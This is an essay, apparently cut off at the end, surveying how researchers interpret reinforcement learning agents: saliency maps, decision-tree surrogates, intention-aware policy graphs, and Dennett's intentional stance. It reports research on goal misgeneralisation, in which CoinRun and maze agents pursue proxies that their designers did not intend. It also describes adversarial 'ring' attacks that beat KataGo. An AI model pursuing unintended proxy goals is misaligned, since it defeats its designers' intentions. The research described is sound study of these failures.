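A saliency map colours the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari games from the screen image. Their program blurs a small patch of the current frame, runs the network on the altered frame and measures how much the output changes. If the patch covers the ball in Pong, for example, the network has less exact information about where the ball is. The score for a patch centred on position (i, j) is

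S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I is the original frame, I′ is the blurred one, and π(I) is the list of numbers that the network turns into action probabilities. The program repeats this for patches spaced five pixels apart and shows the scores in blue. A second map, in red, shows which patches affect the value estimate. The researchers blurred patches instead of covering them with grey squares because a square adds edges, which could affect the output themselves.

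Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the saliency map showed that, as the ball approached, the policy depended on little besides the agent's own paddle. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because this opponent always reacts the same way. A match against an opponent that moved differently would have tested this.

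The researchers tested the maps in a case where they knew the answer. They added pixels at the top of the screen that revealed which move a strong agent would make. They trained one agent with these hints and another with random values in their place. Both agents scored at or above human level, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. The maps clearly showed which agent relied on the hints. In a survey of 31 students, 35.5% correctly judged the agent without hints to have the more robust strategy after watching videos of both, and 58.1% did so after also seeing the maps.

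### Changing the game instead of the picture

The hint pixels show that a map can reveal which inputs matter, but researchers often go further and infer what the agent does with those inputs. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. Forty of them proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would refute this.

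Blurring alters the image but not the state of the game, and it produces frames that never occur in play. Atrey and colleagues instead used a version of the Atari games in which they could move objects and have the game draw the new frame correctly.

Their first test used Breakout, where good players dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. In one frame, the map highlighted the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be just as salient. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern, so the highlighting had depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

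In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the score display was often as salient as the player's own character. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep track of its route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent then earned less reward, usually because it died early, so the saliency map had identified an input that mattered. But the score remained about as salient as before, even though the agent played worse, and changes in its saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27).

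The last test concerned Amidar's enemies, which seemed to become more salient as they came closer. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies showed a clear but weak correlation between distance and salience (−0.28). When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation shrank to −0.03, and none of the other four showed a meaningful effect either.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest explanations but cannot establish them. Their Breakout test measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still have aimed at the shifted tunnel. The agents they tested also had no memory, and Atrey and colleagues warn that repeatedly changing the game would work less well on recurrent agents, which have memory. OpenAI Five is recurrent, and it receives a list of numbers instead of a picture, so researchers would also have to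 decide which numbers to alter together.

### Scoring the maps

Researchers have also tried to score saliency methods automatically. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on four games. It tested whether each map depended on the network's learned weights, because a map that ignores them cannot show what the agent learned. It also tested whether degrading the parts of the input that the map marked as important affected the agent's output. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common version of this second test, removing the features that an explanation marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls. Like blurring, removing features can produce inputs that the agent never encountered in training.

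Huber and colleagues point out that some agents estimate the value of each action, and that these estimates also reflect how good the overall situation is. A patch of the screen can therefore look important because it raises all the estimates equally, even though it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) argue in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that nobody can verify an explanation without knowing the true mechanism. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software that can trace how a pixel depends on the machine's memory and program, and their version matches a standard emulator exactly on all 64 supported games. Researchers could apply an explanation method to this version and compare the result with the console's known workings. There is reason to expect failures, because in 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience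 methods to the type of processor this console uses and could not recover how it was organised, even with perfect data.

So far, Maier and colleagues have demonstrated the tracing on the path from the joystick to the screen, but have not used it to rank saliency methods. Even if a method passed, that would show only that it works on a machine that engineers designed in separate parts, and a trained network may not resemble such a machine.

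*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how saliency changes as an agent learns. It cites an earlier finding that the salient areas gradually came to match where human players look as the agents' scores improved. Measuring these changes makes comparisons between maps less subjective, but an agent could look at the same things as a person and use them differently.

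### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Researchers can train a simpler policy, called a surrogate, to imitate the network, and then interpret the surrogate instead. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of tests, such as whether the nearest target is within ten metres.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) provides a typical example. The researchers recorded 100,000 choices by a group of trained agents, described each situation with 50 numbers, and fitted a tree to each agent. They then tested the trees on 20,000 other situations:

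fidelity = situations where tree and network choose the same action / all situations tested

Trees with up to 15 questions in a row contained about 1,800 questions in total, and those with up to 20 contained about 4,200. A person can follow the path to any one decision but cannot take in the whole tree. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) repeats Zachary Lipton's warning that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network. The study proposes measuring readability by how much time and memory a policy needs to run, as a rough substitute for costly tests with people. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches step by step and tracks performance, so a reader can see which branches the copy needs.

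A tree with high fidelity can still behave very differently from the network it imitates. If a tree agrees with the network in 97% of situations and its errors are spread at random, its chance of making 100 decisions in a row without an error is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A single error can lead to a situation that the original agent would never have reached, where the tree has no examples to go by. Fidelity also weights every situation equally, so a tree can score well by matching routine moves while getting the few decisive ones wrong.

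A tree can also match the network's choices while relying on a different feature. Suppose the network makes a Dota hero retreat whenever its health is low, and in the recorded games this nearly always happens with an enemy close by. A tree that only checks whether an enemy is close may reproduce almost every retreat. But if poison drains the hero's health when no enemy is around, the network retreats and the tree keeps attacking. More recorded games of the same kind would not reveal the difference. Researchers would have to create situations in which the two explanations predict different actions, as Atrey and colleagues did with the score display.

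In *Domain-Level Explainability*, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) doubt that a simplified model could meaningfully preserve superhuman strategies like those of OpenAI Five. They offer no experiment, but one reason to agree is that a decision tree given only the current observation cannot reproduce a choice that depends on something the agent saw a minute ago.

Some researchers also use trees to guess what an agent is trying to do. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the path through the tree that leads to an action to "infer possible intent". In the study's simulated rescue mission, an engineer may either clear rubble as soon as possible or visit unexplored rooms first, and some situations can arise from both behaviours. In those situations, the rules behind a single action may not be enough to decide which aim to attribute to the engineer.

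### Causal explanations for a StarCraft II agent

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, wanted to answer questions such as "why did the agent build supply depots?" and "why didn't it build barracks?". They trained an agent on StarCraft II and described its play with a much simpler model with four actions and nine variables. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the actions as building a supply depot, building barracks, training a unit and attacking. The variables include the numbers of workers, depots, barracks and units.

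The researchers drew a graph by hand showing which variables affect which others. For example, more depots and barracks allow more units, and more units destroy more enemy units and buildings. During the agent's training, a program learned the size of each effect. To explain an action, a second program follows the graph from that action to the variables that bring reward, and reports the first and last steps. For a "why not" question, it works out the state in which the other action would have been best and reports how the actual state differs. In one example, the question is why the agent did not build barracks. The agent had one supply depot, and building barracks would have made sense with three. The program's explanation is that the agent wanted more depots in order to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

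To see whether such answers help people, Madumal and colleagues divided 120 participants evenly into four groups. All the participants watched five short clips of the agent, and three of the groups also received explanations. The participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, earning two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
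|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points, so participants without explanations had learned little they could use. Participants given the simpler causal explanations did significantly better than both those given relevant variables and those given no explanation. Participants given the detailed causal explanations did not. No type of explanation significantly increased trust in the agent.

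The explanations helped people in the study predict this agent's actions, but they reveal little about its network. The graph describes how StarCraft works, and the researchers decided in advance which outcomes count as goals. A different network that built a depot in the same situation would get much the same explanation, even if it had learned only to build one whenever it had enough minerals.

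### How a policy graph assigns an intention

In *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues developed a method that needs only recordings of an agent's behaviour. They tested it on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it to a serving counter.

To build a policy graph, a person first chooses a few statements that describe a situation, such as what the cook is holding, whether the soup is ready and which move leads towards the nearest onion. The program treats all moments with the same description as one state. The graph records how often the agent takes each action in each state, and how often each state follows, across 1,500 recorded games.

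Next, the person lists desires that the agent might have. A desire consists of a set of states and an action that fulfils it there. The desire to serve soup, for instance, applies when the cook faces the serving counter with soup in hand, and the action is to put the soup down. The agent's intention to fulfil desire d from state s is the probability, according to the graph, that it will eventually do so:

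I(s) = sum over all paths from s of P(path) × P(fulfilling action at the end of the path)

If a cook holding soup walks to the counter 80% of the time and serves it there 90% of the time, and never serves it otherwise, the value is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The method attributes an intention when this value reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. It explains an agent's action by finding a desire that the action made more likely to be fulfilled.

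A higher threshold increases reliability, the average probability that an attributed intention will be fulfilled, but reduces coverage, the share of time in which the agent has an attributed intention. Suppose an agent spends 20% of its time in states with a value of 0.9, 30% in states with a value of 0.6, and the rest in states with a value of 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 gives a coverage of 50% and a reliability of 72%. A threshold of 0.8 raises reliability to 90% but reduces coverage to 20%.

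With a threshold of 0.5, the best result in Overcooked was 77% coverage and 91% reliability, for an agent in a divided kitchen. In another kitchen, coverage was only 15% for agents that specialised in serving, because they seemed to be idle most of the time. Reliability means little without coverage. An agent that acted at random also had high reliability, because in a few states it was likely to fulfil a desire by chance, but in the second kitchen it spent less than 0.1% of its time in those states.

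Reliability is also an average of the graph's own estimates rather than a count of fulfilled intentions in new games, and one result suggests that this matters. The researchers built copies of an agent, and each copy chose its actions using one of the agent's graphs. In the divided kitchen, copies based on two simpler graphs lost about 108 points, the original pair's entire average score. Adding the partner's position to the description eliminated this loss. Yet coverage and reliability differed little between the graphs, so these two measures did not show which graphs were poor models of the agent.

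### Intentions found and intentions supplied

A policy graph can show that an agent's behaviour regularly leads to a certain outcome. Such a tendency is a fact about the agent, and the method can fail to find one, as it did for cooks who could not reach the pot or the serving counter. The method finds intentions if "intention" means only a tendency of this kind. But if it means an internal state that represents the outcome and steers the agent towards it, the method only describes the agent as having one, because it does not examine the agent's internals. Evidence for such a state has to come from probes and causal interventions, such as those used on Sokoban agents.

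In *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance*, Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues (2022) describe a system that explains an agent's unfamiliar behaviour by analogy with stored cases that include reasons. From a case in which someone who is cold goes to a fire because fires are warm, it infers that a tired agent goes to a bed because beds are soft. The researchers are explicit that the description is supplied from outside the agent, which they write may be "oblivious to the rationale behind its behaviors".

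*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a stricter test of behaviour. An agent with perfect information shows evidence of intending an outcome only if no other available policy would make that outcome more likely. A cook who serves soup 72% of the time would fail if another route to the counter would raise that to 95%. The test rules out many accidental successes, but it also rules out an agent that pursues a goal clumsily. If every policy makes the outcome equally likely, the agent passes whichever one it follows.

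*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the policy-graph method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. The method could attribute an intention 75.7% of the time, with a reliability of 92.0%. The desires considered included unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign, which a car fulfils by driving near the sign without braking. The method attributed this intention 3.2% of the time. But a car that had failed to detect the sign would behave in the same way, so the graph cannot show whether a car ignored the sign or failed to detect it.

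In one drive, the method detected a lane change too late. The researchers traced this to a lane divider missing from the digital map, so the error was in the description rather than the car. Later in the same drive, the car braked when another vehicle cut in. The list of desires did not include avoiding a collision, so the method explained the braking as a way to help the car change to the left lane, based on a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008.

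## Failures that show what an agent had actually learned

Several of the desires listed for a policy graph may fit an agent's recorded behaviour equally well. Researchers can sometimes tell them apart by changing the game so that each desire would lead to a different action.

### A coin in the wrong place

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. The program keeps generating new levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

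Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this version until they reached the coin reliably, then moved the coin to random places within the agents' reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin, which anyone watching them in training would have said they wanted, and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They contrast it with a capability failure, such as getting stuck or dying on the way.

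The agent still picked up many coins because they were often in its path. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small lead is little evidence of even a weak desire for coins, since, according to the study, it plausibly came from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

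The coin had always been beside a wall, so a third possible explanation, besides "it wants the coin" and "it goes right", was that the agent was heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The agent's value function did not match its policy. The value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimates were highest just before the wall, yet the agent kept walking. One training run had produced a policy of going right and a value function that rated being next to the wall most highly, and neither was about the coin. Anyone who attributes a desire to this agent would have to say whether the policy or the value function expresses it.

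When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the resulting agent ran past it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an independent replication, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level made the agent collect them anywhere. In an ordinary level, with the coin at the far end, an observer would have trouble telling these agents from the original one.

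### Goals that training left undecided

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in mazes. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed in larger and larger regions around the corner. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but the corner kept some influence on where they went until the region was quite large. Agents trained on intermediate regions could be partly described both as wanting the cheese and as going to the corner.

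In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so nothing in the reward favoured one over the other. The agent's choice is therefore hard to call a mistake unless the designers meant it to collect lines.

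A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

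The researchers suggest that agents tend to learn such substitutes when the substitutes are easier to learn or come up more often than the intended goal. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. By this comparison, the key-collecting agent has its own goal, which differs from the one its designers intended.

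### Pong agents that watched the wrong paddle

In the Atari game Pong, the built-in opponent follows the ball, so its paddle shows roughly where the ball is. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared agents trained against an opponent like this with agents trained against one that followed the ball only when it was approaching. The first group seemed to learn a better policy, often winning with 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training. But the researchers suspected that these agents used the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of the ball's position and would do badly against anyone who moved differently, including people.

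Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found more direct evidence by building an agent that people can read. One program lists the objects on the screen, and a second calculates relations between them, such as distances. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then copy it into a decision tree. In the position they show, the tree selected its move using the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. Over 100,000 frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle correlated at 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

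The tree explained only the readable agent, so Delfosse and colleagues also tested ordinary deep networks. They hid the opponent's paddle but let the opponent keep playing. Both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random play. Yet for the deep agents, importance maps (similar to saliency maps) had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which are what a sensible player would watch.

When the researchers left the opponent out of the readable agent's inputs, the agent learned to play well whether the opponent was visible or hidden. Hiding the opponent's paddle therefore did not make the game unplayable, and an agent could win without relying on the opponent. Together with the earlier study, this makes it likely, though not certain, that the deep networks failed for the same reason as the tree.

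### Beating a superhuman Go program

CoinRun and Pong are simple games, and the agents trained on them might have failed because they were weak. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, became the first professional to beat it in an official game, and he needed a two-stone head start, according to the Korean news report *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026).

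In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversaries played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. When they searched ahead, they used KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game. After the researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule, they trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training.

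The second adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo's network playing without search. KataGo normally searches before each move, and it gets stronger with more search steps, called visits. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

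The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. In the games the adversary won, KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

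### Why rings are a problem

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for ordinary groups but fails for groups that form a ring.

KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information mainly from its neighbours. Suppose a stone receives a count of three liberties from the east and has one liberty of its own. The network can then pass a count of four to the stone's western neighbour. This works for a chain of stones, but in a ring the count can travel all the way round and the network adds the same liberties again, so a group that is about to die seems to have plenty.

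Wu observed that editing the position to break the ring often removes KataGo's misjudgement, even when the stones inside are still surrounded. He also estimated that large rings matter in fewer than one in a thousand games, so training put little pressure on the network to correct its method. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, which completed or broke a ring, and found clear differences in a few channels of the network's 26th layer. Later training against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. Wang and colleagues did not edit these channels to see whether KataGo's judgement changed, so they identified a likely location for the error without confirming the mechanism.

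Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether convolution caused the weakness. They trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can directly combine information from distant points on the board. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games, again with a ring. This rules out an explanation that applies only to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because both players have the same blind spot, so neither learns to exploit it and neither loses games because of it. The result leaves open whether the transformer also learned to miscount, since large rings may have been just as rare in its training.

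The network's design may still make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) studied ladders, which are chases that zigzag across the board and depend on distant stones. It used a probe on the frozen network and found that adding transformer blocks to a convolutional network made ladders much easier to recognise. Tseng and colleagues mention that a similar mixed network handled rings better but was still vulnerable.

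### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such a ring, and they later added more. The improved network almost always beat the original adversary, but not new versions of it. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

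| Network attacked | Defence | Visits per move | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from two later attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Research version of KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Different network design | 65,536 | 78% |

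All five of these attacks use rings. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack on the December 2023 network, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

The defences did make attacks harder. An adversary trained from an early checkpoint against the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. KataGo's training has continued, and its project site lists a very strong new network that KataGo began using for self-play in April 2026. The attacks in the table don't show how well that network would resist attack, since the latest official version they targeted was from May 2024.

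### Why success fits several beliefs and desires

An agent's beliefs and desires affect its actions only in combination, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Suppose the CoinRun agent wants the coin, and we calculate how attractive a place is to it:

attraction = probability that the coin is there × value of the coin

In training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that gives the coin a value of 10 is attracted to that end with a strength of 10 (a probability of 1 × a value of 10). An agent that doesn't care about coins but gives the right-hand end itself a value of 10 would behave in exactly the same way, and so would one that wants to reach the wall. We can't tell which description is right from the agent's success on ordinary levels, however many it completes. An observer who assumed that the agent was optimally designed for its task, as in the philosopher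 Daniel Dennett's method, would have picked the coin and been wrong.

Moving the coin helps to test whether the agent wants it, but doesn't settle the question. An agent that wants the coin will still run straight past it if it is 90% sure that the coin is at the far end. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. The experiment therefore counts against the claim that the agent wants the coin only if we also assume that it recognises the coin in its new position.

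Further tests make the coin description harder to defend. An agent that expected the coin at the end should do something different when it finds no coin there, such as turning back. This agent walked through the wall and kept going right. The only evidence that it now believed the coin was even further right is the behaviour that this belief is supposed to explain. The description "it goes right" predicts both results without adding a belief.

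The Pong agents leave more room for disagreement. Perhaps they wanted to return the ball and believed it was level with the opponent's paddle, or perhaps they had only learned to keep the two paddles level. Hiding the opponent cannot show which description is right, because the opponent's paddle is the evidence of the ball's position in the first and the target in the second. Delfosse and colleagues also built a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Both descriptions predict that the agent will line up with the motionless paddle and miss. Making the ball easier to see and continuing training would be more informative. If the agent soon switched to following the ball, that would suggest the paddle had only been a cue to the ball's position, although the reward for returning the ball could also have taught the agent a new habit.

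### Whether people are any different

One strange failure isn't enough to show that an agent has no beliefs, since people have blind spots and misplaced habits too. Someone who has moved house may drive to the old address after work and still want to get home, just as a chess player who falls into a trap still wants to win.

KataGo's blunders show at most that whatever it has in place of a belief about whether a group is safe does not cover groups that form a ring. They do not show that it has no beliefs about Go at all. People's beliefs have similar limits. For example, someone may add up prices correctly but get confused by percentages.

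But people usually recover in a way that KataGo did not. The driver notices the mistake on arriving, and Tseng and colleagues point out that it is easy to teach a novice to defend against the ring attack. KataGo trained on many examples of the attack and still lost to rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside, differences that hardly matter to a human. The comparison is partly unfair, since KataGo's weights stay fixed during a match and it can't learn from a defeat as a person would. But that is less of an excuse for its failure to generalise after retraining, which suggests that the network had learned about many particular rings without learning what they have in common.

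### Failures of goal and failures of competence

A failure counts against a supposed goal when the agent could have achieved that goal, had the information it needed, and skilfully did something else. The CoinRun agent is a good example. It could jump to a coin as easily as over an enemy, the coin was on the screen, and the agent's value estimates were the same with or without the coin. The key-collecting agent is a weaker case because it also opened chests. It pursued more keys than it could use, but that doesn't show that it had no goal of opening chests.

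KataGo's defeats show a lack of competence, and nothing suggests that it was competently pursuing some other result. Its search is ordinary code that looks for moves with a high estimated chance of winning, and this estimate was wrong when a ring of its stones was in danger. OpenAI Five's ten straight losses to a team that avoided fights probably also show a lack of competence, since the agent defended its base but did so too slowly.

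Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong result goal misalignment, but by this standard it is closer to a failure of competence. With the opponent hidden, the agents played no better than chance, so they were not skilfully achieving some other goal. The case for goal misalignment would be much stronger if researchers moved the opponent's paddle independently of the ball and the agent accurately copied the paddle's movements while a clearly visible ball went past.

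## The argument that opacity justifies attributing beliefs and desires

It is natural to say that KataGo lost to its adversary because it believed its ring of stones was safe. People who say this can reply to critics that they have no better explanation, since they can't find the reason in the network's weights, and that a description in terms of beliefs and goals fits most of what the program does. Philosophers and computer scientists developed this argument from opacity in the 1970s, before deep learning, for programs that people had written line by line.

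### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone might predict a chess computer's next move. He distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances.

From the physical stance, you predict the machine's behavior from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. You could trace the effects of each input through the circuits until the machine printed its move, although Dennett calls this a "pointless and herculean labor". This stance is mostly useful when something has gone wrong, for example when the machine is not plugged in.

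From the design stance, you predict what a system will do from what its parts are for, assuming that each part does its job. A typist knows that a bell will ring near the margin without knowing what the bell is made of. If you have the code of the chess program, you can work out its next move by following the instructions. The parts can be as large as a routine that generates strategies or as small as a single switch, so you can describe one machine's design at several levels.

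When you take the intentional stance toward a chess computer, you treat it as a rational agent. You ask what its most rational move would be, given its goals, the rules of chess and its information, including any misinformation. Dennett thinks it is a small step from there to calling the information the computer's beliefs and the goals its desires.

He recommends this stance to people playing against a chess computer because the best chess programs had become "too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance". An opponent who could not predict the program's moves by studying its code could still ask what a good player would do.

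Dennett expects the intentional stance to be useful when two things are both true: predicting a system from its physical state or design is impractical, and we have reason to presume that the system is well designed for its goals. He imagines the inhabitants of another planet. However different they are from us, if natural selection has shaped them, their behaviour will mostly suit their needs, so we can work out what they ought to want and notice, and predict their actions from that. Without some such reason to presume good design, our failure to understand them would not be enough for us to expect the stance to work.

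For a trained agent, training takes the place of natural selection. OpenAI Five was rewarded for winning over a long period of training, which is a reason to presume that its behaviour suits winning. But training selects only for success in the situations it contains, so the presumption is weaker in unfamiliar situations. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin is an example.

Trained networks are also opaque in a way that Dennett's chess programs were not. Those programs were too complex to follow during a game, but programmers had given every routine a purpose. The design stance can explain a single multiplication in OpenAI Five, but OpenAI has no design description of the agent's strategy. Unlimited time would therefore have helped someone playing against a chess program understand its moves more than it would help someone explain why OpenAI Five retreated in Dota 2.

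Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, applies Dennett's reasoning to learned systems. When Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, faced AlphaGo, he could not predict its moves from how the program worked and could only consider what a rational opponent would do to win. Bridewell holds that AlphaGo contains nothing structured like a belief or an intention, but that this does not affect how useful the strategy is.

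Dennett likewise sets aside the question of whether the chess computer really has beliefs. Calling them "belief-analogues" or "information complexes" instead would not change anyone's predictions. The choice of stance is practical. One person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it.

### McCarthy's six reasons

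In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy reached a similar position, drawing on programming practice. He holds that ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for those whose structure is "very incompletely known".

He then makes the case harder for himself by considering a program whose complete code we have. Anyone could determine its behaviour by simulating the program and its environment, without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy still finds six reasons to ascribe them:

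1. We usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what we do know about it.
2. A simulation may be a billion times too slow, or we may know too little about the environment to run one, whereas we can often predict the effects of a belief without any computer.
3. Beliefs may let us derive general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish.
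4. Beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the code.
5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with finding faults.
6. They may be the best way to describe how one program differs from another.

McCarthy calls all of these reasons epistemological, meaning they concern limits on what we can find out and use. They explain why people benefit from ascribing beliefs to a program, but they don't show that the program would have beliefs if nobody were trying to understand it.

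McCarthy's fourth reason applies more strongly to OpenAI Five than to any program of 1979, since 159 million weights are harder to read than code. His fifth reason hardly applies. He describes someone repairing a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. If the system refuses to run a user's program, it may believe that the user's quota is exhausted, and the repairer can look for where it stores the quota. An engineer who suspects that OpenAI Five believes Roshan is unbeatable has no such place to look, because no designer put the belief there.

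McCarthy also restricts which beliefs we may ascribe. They should include the obvious consequences of one another, change sensibly as new information arrives, be as consistent as possible and make the machine's behaviour somewhat rational given its goals. He also says we should ascribe no more beliefs than we need, so we should ascribe none to a stone. He compares the task to solving a coded message. Nobody proves that a solution is unique, but people almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short. This comparison is too optimistic for an agent like the one in CoinRun, whose behaviour in ordinary levels fits more than one desire.

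Alan Turing (1950) anticipated the situation of OpenAI's developers. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. He expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Turing did not treat this ignorance by itself as a sign of intelligence. In the same passage, he wrote that most programs we could put into a machine would make it do things we can't make sense of, or that look completely random.

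### The argument in steps

These ideas combine into an argument with two premises about the agent:

1. We cannot in practice predict or explain the agent's behaviour from its physical state or its design.
2. We can predict or explain much of its behaviour by supposing that it has certain beliefs and desires.

The conclusion depends on which further premise we add:

- If only one kind of description works, we may use it. We may therefore say that the agent believes and wants things.
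- If one description explains the behaviour better than any other, we have some reason to think it is true. We therefore have evidence that the agent has beliefs and desires.
- Having beliefs and desires consists in being predictable in this way. The agent therefore has them.

Someone who describes an agent in mental terms because they are useful, without claiming that it has a mind, is making an as-if attribution. Concluding that the agent has beliefs regardless of who describes it is a realist attribution.

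Dennett's 1971 paper supports only the claim that we may attribute beliefs and desires. His later essay "True Believers" goes much further. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of that essay, quotes him as holding that "all there is to being a true believer" is being reliably predictable from the intentional stance.

In conversation, people often leave out the second premise and say that nobody understands the agent, so we may as well say it has beliefs. A program Turing wrote shows why this shorter argument fails.

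### A program that nobody could predict

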